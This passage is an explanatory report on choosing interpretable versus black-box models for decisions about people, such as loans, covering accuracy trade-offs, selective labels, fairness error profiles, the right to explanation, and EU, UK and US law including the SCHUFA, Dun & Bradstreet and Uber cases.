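| Students, precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in the top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Overall accuracy gives the county no good reason to choose the black box over the interpretable model. But for every 1,000 houses assessors visited, the black box would send them to 70 more of the right ones.

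Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model, and tried to identify each model's most important input and predict its output for a particular student or house. Performance on either task did not differ statistically significantly between the two kinds of model, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many assumed that the input at the top of a decision tree must be the most important one, even though the instructions showed otherwise.

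The participants spent about ten minutes on the survey and had nothing at stake. They also saw a random forest with a precision of 0.78 on the houses, not the model that reached 0.85. Predicting a model's output is also a different task from finding a fault in it, as the pneumonia researchers did with their curves. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that staff will understand a model just because statisticians call it interpretable.

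For images and text, the case for black boxes is much stronger. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with typical heads, throats and feathers from its training pictures, and is about as accurate as an ordinary network. People can see which parts it matched, but they can't follow the whole calculation because a neural network still computes how similar the parts are. Nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a document or answer questions about it.

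Rudin also says that complex networks can't do much for noisy problems, which may be too strong. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, but a simple model won't necessarily reach that limit. Newer systems such as TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, can do very well on small datasets with little tuning. Neither Goethals's team nor Bell and colleagues tested such a system, so their results may understate what a black box can now achieve.

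Even where a black box is only slightly better, an organisation might be able to keep the extra accuracy and explain the results afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much the organisation would lose by doing so. They trained four kinds of black box on 13 tabular datasets. On the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model that sums one curve per input. Given 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would put about 17 more pairs in the right order than the additive model would.

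The researchers then built a predictor from explanations of the black box. They used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, so that income might add 0.2 to an applicant's score and debts might subtract 0.1. They averaged these contributions into a curve for each input and added up the curves. The resulting predictor had an AUC of 0.895, nearly as high as the additive model's. On this evidence, a lender could use the black box and still show people almost as much as the additive model would have shown them. Selbæk and Hammer say their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's position but don't settle the question, since people may also need to audit or challenge a decision.

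A sum of separate SHAP curves can't show interactions between inputs, such as debt mattering more for people with low incomes. According to the paper, the black boxes' remaining advantage comes from these interactions. Across the 13 datasets, the curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. A reviewer who read them would learn about the part of the black box that a simpler model could have reproduced, but not the part that made it more accurate. The additive model also lacked terms for pairs of inputs, which the pneumonia model had, so a better interpretable model might have closed some of the gap.

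### When the less accurate model does better

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy can be lethal. They are replying to London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". A black box's accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on its advice. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and they are more likely to reject it if they are experts or if the algorithm seems opaque.

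Doctors may also want something other than the most accurate answer. Some practitioners in a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge themselves. For that purpose, it helps to know why the software chose an area.

Users can also see what an interpretable model leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. A judge using the three-rule list could see at a glance that seriousness isn't in it.

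Hatherley and colleagues give no figures, but an invented example shows how large these effects would have to be. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on its own, and $c$ the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch and correct. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

$$a+(1-a)c$$

Suppose an interpretable model is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch 20% of its mistakes. The final decisions are right 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 92% of the time. A black box is right 91% of the time, but reviewers catch only 5% of its mistakes because they can't tell when to doubt it. The final decisions are then right 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 91.45% of the time, so the interpretable model leads to better decisions even though it is less accurate on its own.

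The two come out even when they leave the same share of mistakes uncorrected:

$$(1-a_I)(1-c_I)=(1-a_B)(1-c_B)$$

The subscript $I$ stands for the interpretable model and $B$ for the black box. If the other figures stay the same, reviewers have to catch 14.5% of the interpretable model's mistakes for it to break even with the black box. If they catch 20%, the black box needs an accuracy of about 91.6% to break even, or about 16% fewer mistakes than the interpretable model makes. If reviewers catch the same share of mistakes with both models, the more accurate model always does better. This includes fully automatic decisions, which nobody reviews.

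The formula assumes that reviewers never overrule a correct answer, but they do. The interpretable model would lose its advantage if reviewers overruled just 0.6% of its correct answers and none of the black box's. Bell's experiment also gives little reason to expect that reviewers will catch four times as many mistakes just because they can read the model. Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy alone doesn't settle the choice, but an organisation that relies on their argument should measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes and how often they overrule correct answers.

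### Running the comparison

An organisation can compare models on its own records. It needs only the black box's scores, so it can do this even when the seller keeps the model secret. For the lender, the steps would be:

1. Choose the measure and the margin before training anything. If the lender can fund only a quarter of its applicants, it should count mistakes in the top-ranked quarter. The margin is the number of extra mistakes it would accept in return for a model it can read. The manager who answers for the decisions should set it, and the company selling the black box should have no say.
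2. Set aside the most recent year's loans for the final comparison.
3. Train several standard models on the older loans, including boosted trees, a neural network, a pretrained model such as TabPFN and a logistic regression. Compare them on older loans kept out of training. If they all do about equally well, there is probably an accurate interpretable model to find.
4. Put as much work into the interpretable models as into the black boxes. Try an additive model with curves, a scorecard and an optimised rule list. Have loan officers check these for odd effects, as before, and retrain every model if the data need correcting. If a gap remains, train an interpretable model to reproduce the best black box's predictions, which gave Goethals's team a slight improvement on average.
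5. Run the best model of each kind on the loans set aside, and count the cases where only one of them is right. Suppose that out of 10,000 loans, only the black box is right about 180 and only the interpretable model about 120. The black box makes 60 fewer mistakes, with a 95% margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{180+120}\approx34$. With 1,000 loans and the same proportions, the difference would be 6, give or take 11, and the lender would need more data.
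6. If staff review the decisions, give them a sample of old cases with each model's output, some of it wrong. Record how many mistakes they catch and how many correct answers they overrule, then work out the accuracy of the final decisions.
7. Use the interpretable model if it comes within the margin, or if the reviewed decisions are at least as good with it. Otherwise, write down which models the lender tried and how accurate each one was, so that anyone who has to approve the black box can see what it adds.

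## What changes when the decision is about a person

Suppose the lender runs this comparison and the network beats the best interpretable model by more than the margin the lender set. That would be almost enough to justify using a black-box model in a chess engine. It isn't enough for loans, because the lender's own decisions affect which outcomes it sees, and because the lender may owe applicants something even if its system is accurate.

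### Outcomes that nobody sees

The lender knows the outcomes of only the loans it made, so it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is the *selective labels* problem, which parole boards also face. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that people hope to improve.

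Suppose 200 people with low recorded incomes apply for loans. Loan officers interview them and approve 50, who can all show something the records leave out, such as a signed contract for a better job. Two of the 50 default, which is 4%. A network trained on these records predicts that 4% of people with low incomes will default, and recommends lending to all 200. If 45 of the other 150 would have defaulted, the true rate is 47 in 200, or 23.5%. Testing the network on loans kept out of training would not reveal the mistake, because the officers chose those borrowers in the same way. The other 105 people they refused would have repaid, but the records don't show that refusing them was a mistake.

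Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around part of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, and some judges release many more defendants than others. The lender could use the same method if it assigned applications to its officers at random. Suppose a lenient officer approves 80 of 100 applicants, of whom 12 default, and a strict officer approves 60 of 100, of whom 7 default. The lender knows how all 80 of the lenient officer's loans turned out, so it can remove the 20 borrowers the network rates riskiest and count the defaults among the other 60. If only 4 of them defaulted, the network did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

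Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Those estimates cover all defendants, so they depend on assumptions about how the jailed ones would have behaved. Comparing lenient and strict judges requires fewer assumptions, but it provides no information about defendants whom even the lenient judges jail.

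A simpler option for a lender is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. If it would normally refuse 400 people a year but lends to 20 of them, and 14 repay, then about 280 of the 400 would probably have repaid, give or take 80. The lender can accept the losses as the price of the information, but a parole board can hardly release randomly chosen prisoners it considers dangerous.

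### Forecasts that change the result

A prediction about a person can also help to bring about what it predicts. Computer scientists call this *performative prediction*. Suppose 5% of a certain group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges more when it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments push some borrowers into default. In this invented example, the default rate is

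$$d = 0.05 + 0.5\,p$$

where $p$ is the rate the lender predicts. If it predicts 5%, 7.5% default. It retrains on the new records and predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. The figures settle at 10%, where the prediction and the result agree.

At that point the model would pass any accuracy test, including one on new borrowers. But the higher interest rate causes half of the defaults. The lender could discover this by charging randomly chosen borrowers the ordinary rate, but not by checking its predictions against its records. Forecasts can also prevent the outcomes they predict, as the doctors' fears for asthmatics with pneumonia did.

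### People who adapt, and people who disagree

Publishing a rule for granting loans changes what applicants do, whereas tumours don't respond to a published rule for spotting them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) distinguishes three ways people respond. A job applicant who lies about past experience is *gaming* the system, which means getting a good result without deserving it. One who removes signs of gender from a CV, because the software wrongly counts them against women, is correcting an error. One who takes a course in software that the job requires has become a better candidate. Only gaming makes the decisions worse, although all three make the system's old test results less reliable.

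People also disagree about what the system should achieve. Criminal courts are supposed to accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction. Cofone and Strandburg think that refusing food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse than giving them to a family that doesn't. They also suggest that society might want lenders to take more risks on student loans than on other loans, because education benefits people besides the borrower. A bank's shareholders might disagree. More data can show how many mistakes of each kind a system makes, but not how many good applicants a lender should refuse to avoid one default.

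### Vredenburgh's argument for explanations

Suppose the lender has dealt with these problems as well as it can, and its network is accurate. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people subject to such decisions still have a right to an explanation, because they need one to look after their own interests. Vredenburgh calls this *informed self-advocacy*, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and holding the decision-maker to account for mistakes or unfairness.

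The argument is about institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid, including private firms that control something important, such as credit or jobs. Vredenburgh holds that power in these institutions is legitimate only if people can adjust their behaviour to the rules and get mistakes corrected. A right must also protect people better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. The right to an explanation does not apply when little is at stake, as with a spam filter.

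Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. A *normative* explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need to challenge the rule or how someone applied it. A *causal* explanation describes what generally produces the result the rule rewards, such as the habits that make borrowers more likely to repay. Neither has to trace how the system handled a particular case.

The case of Kyle Behm shows why Vredenburgh thinks evidence of unfairness isn't enough. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that each required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most people told only that they had scored red would not have known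 they had anything to complain about. They would have needed to know what the test was supposed to measure and why employers thought it mattered.

Knowing a system's general rule can be enough to show that its decision about a person is wrong. An Australian welfare system looked for people who had received too much in benefits by spreading their annual income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose somebody earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. The system would assign them $1,000 in every fortnight and calculate that they owed money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal jobs could show that their debts were mistaken without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

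Vredenburgh proposes giving everyone the general rule and free experts to help them apply it. This answers the objection that an explanation simple enough to understand will be too vague to use, while one tailored to each person will cost too much. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

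The argument works well against an institution that has a rule and won't reveal it. It is less convincing for the lender's network, which has no short rule to reveal. Vredenburgh suggests describing such systems with a simpler model that imitates them. But Rudin's objection to such imitations applies here, because an inaccurate one could lead people to spend a year paying off debts that hardly affect the network's decision. Even accurate advice about what makes people repay loans might not help them get a loan from this lender.

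Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only abstract and slightly inaccurate explanations, and would judge these by what is at stake. Nobody should use a system that imposes serious harms or decides on things people are entitled to if those people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. If a system distributes benefits, such as jobs, a rough explanation may be enough if all candidates are equally well informed. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when discussing American law, which would put the lender under the stricter rule.

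According to the research group MINT's summary of *No right to an explanation* (2025), the philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue against a general right to an explanation because it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, though they accept that explanations are sometimes important. Vredenburgh's own examples partly support them. The Australians were helped by a description of one faulty step and a way to dispute the debt.

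### Contesting a mistake

A narrower argument for disclosure is that people need information to get mistakes corrected. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, distinguish correcting a mistake from *recourse*, which in computer science usually means a list of changes that would reverse a decision. Recourse assumes that the decision was right. Suppose the lender's file lists an $8,000 debt that an applicant paid off last year, and the applicant has no other debts. Advice to reduce their debts by $5,000 would be useless. The applicant needs to see the figure in the file and have someone at the lender who can correct it and reconsider the application.

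Applicants need to see the facts on file about them even when the network is highly accurate. A network that is right about 95% of loans will still make some mistakes because of bad records that only the applicants can recognise. Showing them those facts costs the lender little and doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

However, this argument justifies less than a full explanation. An applicant can correct a fact or object to a criterion, such as the use of a home address. But an applicant whose file is accurate can't prove that the prediction was wrong, because once the lender refuses the loan, nobody will find out whether they would have repaid it. The most they can do is offer new evidence, such as the contract for a better job. A reviewer who only reruns the network can't take that evidence into account, so the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the network.

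Formal rights of appeal often don't work well. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, which covered decisions to remove content made by both people and software. Some platforms had no appeal process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble finding out how to start, or never got an answer. Lyons and colleagues also analysed 65 responses to a consultation on AI ethics in Australia. The respondents disagreed about what it means to be able to contest a decision, but generally expected the same processes whether an algorithm or a person had made it.

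### Are machines held to a higher standard?

If people should be able to contest human and algorithmic decisions in the same way, it matters how well humans explain theirs. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that they don't do it very well. Loan officers, for example, may decide largely on a first impression, and one researcher quoted in the paper says that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance than an unshaven one. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without realising it. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that the public objects more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

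Zerilli and colleagues think people should have some right to an explanation, but they object to requiring an account of a system's inner workings, which nobody demands of a judge's brain. They prefer the kind of explanation people give each other, in terms of aims, beliefs and the factors that mattered most. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the *intentional stance*. The lender's explanation might be "the system aims to avoid defaults, and your recent missed payments counted most against you".

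Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in two steps. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second step is weaker. If loan officers base decisions on grooming and invent the reasons, that is a good argument for making them more transparent too. Courts and public bodies already have to give reasons, partly because people don't trust officials' unexplained judgment.

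The first step also leaves out some practical differences. An applicant can ask a loan officer a further question or mention the new job, and the officer may change their mind. A network that takes 30 numbers as input has no input for the new job. Loan officers also differ, so an applicant whom one officer misjudges can try another. If every bank buys the same network, it will refuse the same person everywhere. This may have happened to Behm, whose applications all included a personality test. Vredenburgh similarly argues that an explanation of any one credit-scoring model matters less if banks use several.

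Defenders of a double standard add that explanations in terms of aims and beliefs fail when a technical detail makes a machine malfunction. If a driverless car hits a lorry, "it believed the road was clear" doesn't help an investigator who needs to know why the camera software missed the lorry. Similarly, if a network lowers a score because someone typed an address in an unusual format, "it judged you unlikely to repay" doesn't reveal the fault. People also have a right to privacy that limits how closely anyone may examine their minds, and a network has no such right.

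This is a good reason to give engineers and investigators more access to a machine than anyone has to a loan officer's brain, but a weaker reason to give every applicant a technical account, which most couldn't use. So Zerilli and colleagues are largely right about what an applicant should receive, but their argument doesn't show that a lender may use a system that nobody can investigate.

### Secrecy that suits the decision-maker

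The lender may prefer not to give an explanation even when a useful one exists. Cofone and Strandburg analyse secrecy as a *principal-agent problem*, which arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has different interests and knows more, as the teacher does with the school in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. They treat the public as the principal and count private lenders and employers among its agents, because laws such as those against discrimination require them to serve public goals as well as their own. An agent may put too little effort into avoiding mistakes that don't harm it, and then keep the system secret so that nobody notices.

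Their test starts with the *error profile*, which is how often a system makes each kind of mistake, overall and for each social group. A lender can mistakenly refuse people who would have repaid or approve people who default. If both mistakes are rare in every group, the lender has probably designed the system responsibly. If both are common, it should have to justify using the system at all. Between these extremes, the error profile is suspicious if one kind of mistake is much more common than the other without a good social reason, or if the mistakes fall differently on different groups. Either pattern creates a presumption in favour of disclosure, which the lender can rebut by explaining the pattern. If it can't, it has to reveal more, in stages.

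Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 800 in each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but refused | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Would default, but approved | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All mistakes | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The network is 90% accurate for both groups, so a report on accuracy alone would show no problem. But good applicants in group B are twice as likely to be refused. Cofone and Strandburg call this *disparate asymmetry* and cite COMPAS as a real case. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and White defendants, but it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants.

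The lender may have little reason to correct this. Suppose it earns $500 on each repaid loan, and better data on group B would cost $50,000 and prevent 40 false refusals. The lender would gain only $20,000, so it won't buy the data. But if each false refusal also costs the applicant $2,000, the total benefit is $100,000, and the public would want the lender to buy it. Under the test, the lender would have to explain the gap, and a regulator could then ask how much it would cost to close.

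A gap in false refusals does not prove that the lender did anything wrong. Suppose a different score puts applicants into two bands, and in both groups 90% of people in the upper band repay and 50% of those in the lower band do. The lender lends only to the upper band. If 800 of group A's 1,000 applicants are in the upper band, 820 of the 1,000 would repay, and the lender refuses 100 of those 820, or 12%. If only 500 of group B's 1,000 applicants are in the upper band, 700 would repay, and the lender refuses 250 of those 700, or 36%. Yet each band has the same repayment rate in both groups, and the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Cofone and Strandburg write that differences between groups are "highly suggestive" of a principal-agent problem, which is too strong for a case like this. Their procedure can still handle it, because the lender gets a chance to explain, and a regulator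 might reasonably ask whether better information could identify the borrowers in the lower band who would repay.

Selective labels are a more serious difficulty. In the table, the lender knows that it refused 180 people in group A and 260 in group B, but not that 40 and 80 of them would have repaid. An error profile based only on past borrowers leaves out the refused applicants, the people it most needs to cover. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a decision-maker can estimate these numbers, for instance by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. They count it against a decision-maker if it can't produce an error profile for an important decision. They would also require it to publish how many people it approves in each group, which it always knows, and a large difference could be enough to create the presumption.

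Approval rates alone can't distinguish a biased lender from one whose applicants differ between groups. Repayment records from the first example provide more evidence: 60 of the 820 borrowers in group A defaulted (7.3%), compared with 20 of the 740 in group B (2.7%). This suggests that the lender holds group B to a higher standard, though averages can mislead if one group has more very safe borrowers. Lending to some refused applicants at random would give better evidence, but it would take time. A tenth of those refused is only 18 people in one group and 26 in the other, too few to tell whether 22% or 31% of them would have repaid.

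### Trade secrets and gaming

Decision-makers usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would help competitors copy the system or applicants cheat. Cofone and Strandburg think both claims are sometimes true, but that decision-makers have an interest in exaggerating them. Neither claim justifies hiding the system's error profile, because disclosing it wouldn't help anyone copy the system or fool it.

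The public has a reason to protect trade secrets only if firms would otherwise invest too little in new systems. That reason hardly applies when a government builds its own system or pays a company to design one, because public money already covers the cost. It is also weak for a system that makes many mistakes, because there is little worth copying. It is strongest for an accurate commercial system, but it doesn't justify permanent secrecy even there. A trade secret normally lasts only until competitors take the product apart or invent it independently. Competitors can't reconstruct a lender's network this way, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the lender has the data.

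Secrecy can also help a worse product succeed, as it may have done with Epic's sepsis model. If buyers can't judge a product's quality, the company has less reason to improve it. When a secret deserves protection, Cofone and Strandburg would have the company show the details to an independent auditor, a regulator or a court. They would also have it publish the sources of its training data and what it trained the system to predict. The company can disclose all this even if the network is too complex for anyone to follow.

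For gaming, they set four conditions, and disclosure is a serious risk only if all of them hold:

- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change, unlike their age or past convictions.
- Changing it costs them less than they would gain.
- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

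A charity that wants committed staff could require ten hours of volunteering, but anyone can do that to get a job. If it required ten hours a week for five years, few people would fake commitment, and the rule would identify committed applicants more accurately. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that accurate systems are usually hard to game. They allow for exceptions, such as police identifying gang members by watching the gang's secret meeting place, which works very well until the gang finds out and moves. The lender can't tell from its error profile alone whether its system is easy to game, because the profile describes how applicants behaved before they knew the rule.

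If a system makes a moderate number of mistakes, the types of mistakes can show whether a fear of people gaming its rules is plausible. A lender that approves many people who default is inconsistent if it says it must keep its rules secret to stop undeserving applicants. The fear is more believable if the lender wrongly approves few applicants and wrongly refuses many, but then more applicants could also use the rules to correct mistakes about themselves.

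Cofone and Strandburg concede that the best available system is sometimes a secret one that people could game, because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build. In that case, they would have the decision-maker publish only what applicants can't exploit and show the rest to an oversight body. A lender might tell everyone that it considers debts and missed payments, tell each refused applicant what its file says about them, and let only the regulator see that moving money between accounts just before applying raises the score.

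## What the law requires to be explained

The lender has to obey the laws of each place where it lends. Few of these laws ban black boxes outright, but most entitle people to ask for information about a decision. A lender that can't supply this information is breaking the law, even if its network is accurate.

Laws differ in what they require to be explained. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) lists three questions that a legal explanation may have to answer: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar people get different results? American credit law requires an answer to the first question, and the EU's highest court has suggested that answering the second may be enough. None of the rules below plainly entitles an applicant to an answer to the third.

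Sometimes the law requires no explanation. Under American product liability law, someone injured by a badly designed product can win damages without showing how the manufacturer came to design it that way.

These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | Applies from | Who may ask | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 15(1)(h) | 25 May 2018 | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in plain language |
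| EU consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 | Consumers whose credit assessment involved automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, though this is open to dispute | People who think a decision based on a listed high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
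| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Anyone subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and a way to contest it before a person |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 1977, for the duty to give reasons | Anyone refused credit | The specific principal reasons |
| California's automated decision rules | 1 January 2027 | Consumers subject to a significant automated decision | The system's purpose, its logic and how the business used the result |

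### Automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated ..." that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and insist that a human step in.

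Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether a decision of this kind has been made. If it has, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about its likely consequences.

A decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee merely clicks "approve". European regulators said in guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). But if a loan officer does weigh each case, Article 22 no longer applies, and neither does the right to an explanation that depends on it. Adding a human reviewer could therefore reduce what a lender has to explain, even though the applicant would understand the network no better than before.

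*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was the first ruling on credit scores by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, which it said were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

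The German court that heard her case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also held Article 22 to be a prohibition in principle, so the article protects people who have never objected. The German court still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

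Austrian courts have since limited who can use the ruling. A man asked a credit agency to explain a score that a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. A lower court found that the company could automatically refuse payment by instalments if a score was too low, and thought that this possibility was enough. On 11 June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned the judgment because nobody had established that the company based any decision about him on the score. Limiting the right to actual decisions is a reasonable reading of the text, but it can be hard on applicants, since a shop that leaves out the option to pay later may never tell them that it has decided anything.

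### A refused phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court and argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her anything more.

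The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and the court held that this didn't let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency still gave her no further explanation, and when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the facts the agency had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different facts got the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to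 want a check, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't explain why the phone company had refused her.

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in its preamble. A Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR requires to be explained, and on 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation". They are entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and easily understood form, so that they can contest an automated decision.

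A complex formula like the expert's doesn't satisfy this requirement, however accurate it is, and neither does a description of every step, because most people couldn't understand either. Even if the calculation is very complicated, the organisation has to make clear which of the person's data it used and how. This is the closest EU data protection law comes to banning black boxes that nobody can explain. The lender in our example would break the law if it automatically refused someone and could say only that nobody understands the network.

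The CJEU suggested that an explanation could tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt. This helps organisations with complicated models, because they can work out the answer by running the model again with different inputs. But the CJEU said only that a national court "could" find such an explanation sufficient, so a lender can't be sure that it will always be enough.

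The words "actually applied" are at least as important. They require what this report calls a faithful explanation, so a plausible account isn't enough if the agency did something else. The CJEU said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference between the favourable result it had described to CK and the one that led to her refusal.

The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Instead, an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person asking for it may see. Cofone and Strandburg proposed much the same solution. It also lets somebody other than the agency check the explanation, including against other people's scores, even if CK never sees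 them.

The judgment came more than five years after CK first won, but later claimants may not have to wait as long. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment to a credit agency in May 2025 and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the authority, removed some of them permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

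The case started in France, where a human rights group complained to the regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of Europe's data protection regulators, gives two grounds for the fine: Uber made fully automated decisions that Article 22 forbids, and it told drivers less about them than Article 13 requires. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) emphasises that no human took part in the decisions.

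Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that its policies include human review, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short, and that it never automated a permanent removal. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the maximum about €1.78 billion and the fine a little under half of that.

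These grounds apply whether or not the software is hard to understand. If Uber had automatically removed every driver whose average rating fell below a published number, anyone could have understood the rule, but the decisions would still have been fully automated. Likewise, a lender that uses an interpretable model can still be subject to Article 22.

### New EU rules on credit and high-risk systems

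The EU's new consumer credit directive has placed further duties on the lender since 20 November 2026. Applicants rely on their own country's law implementing the directive. Under Article 18(8), when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

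Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the directive's threshold is much lower than the GDPR's. The processing only has to be "involved", so a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by having a loan officer make the final decision. But the directive doesn't define "logic", and Górski lists answers that might count, from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. National courts will probably look to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which interprets similar words in the GDPR.

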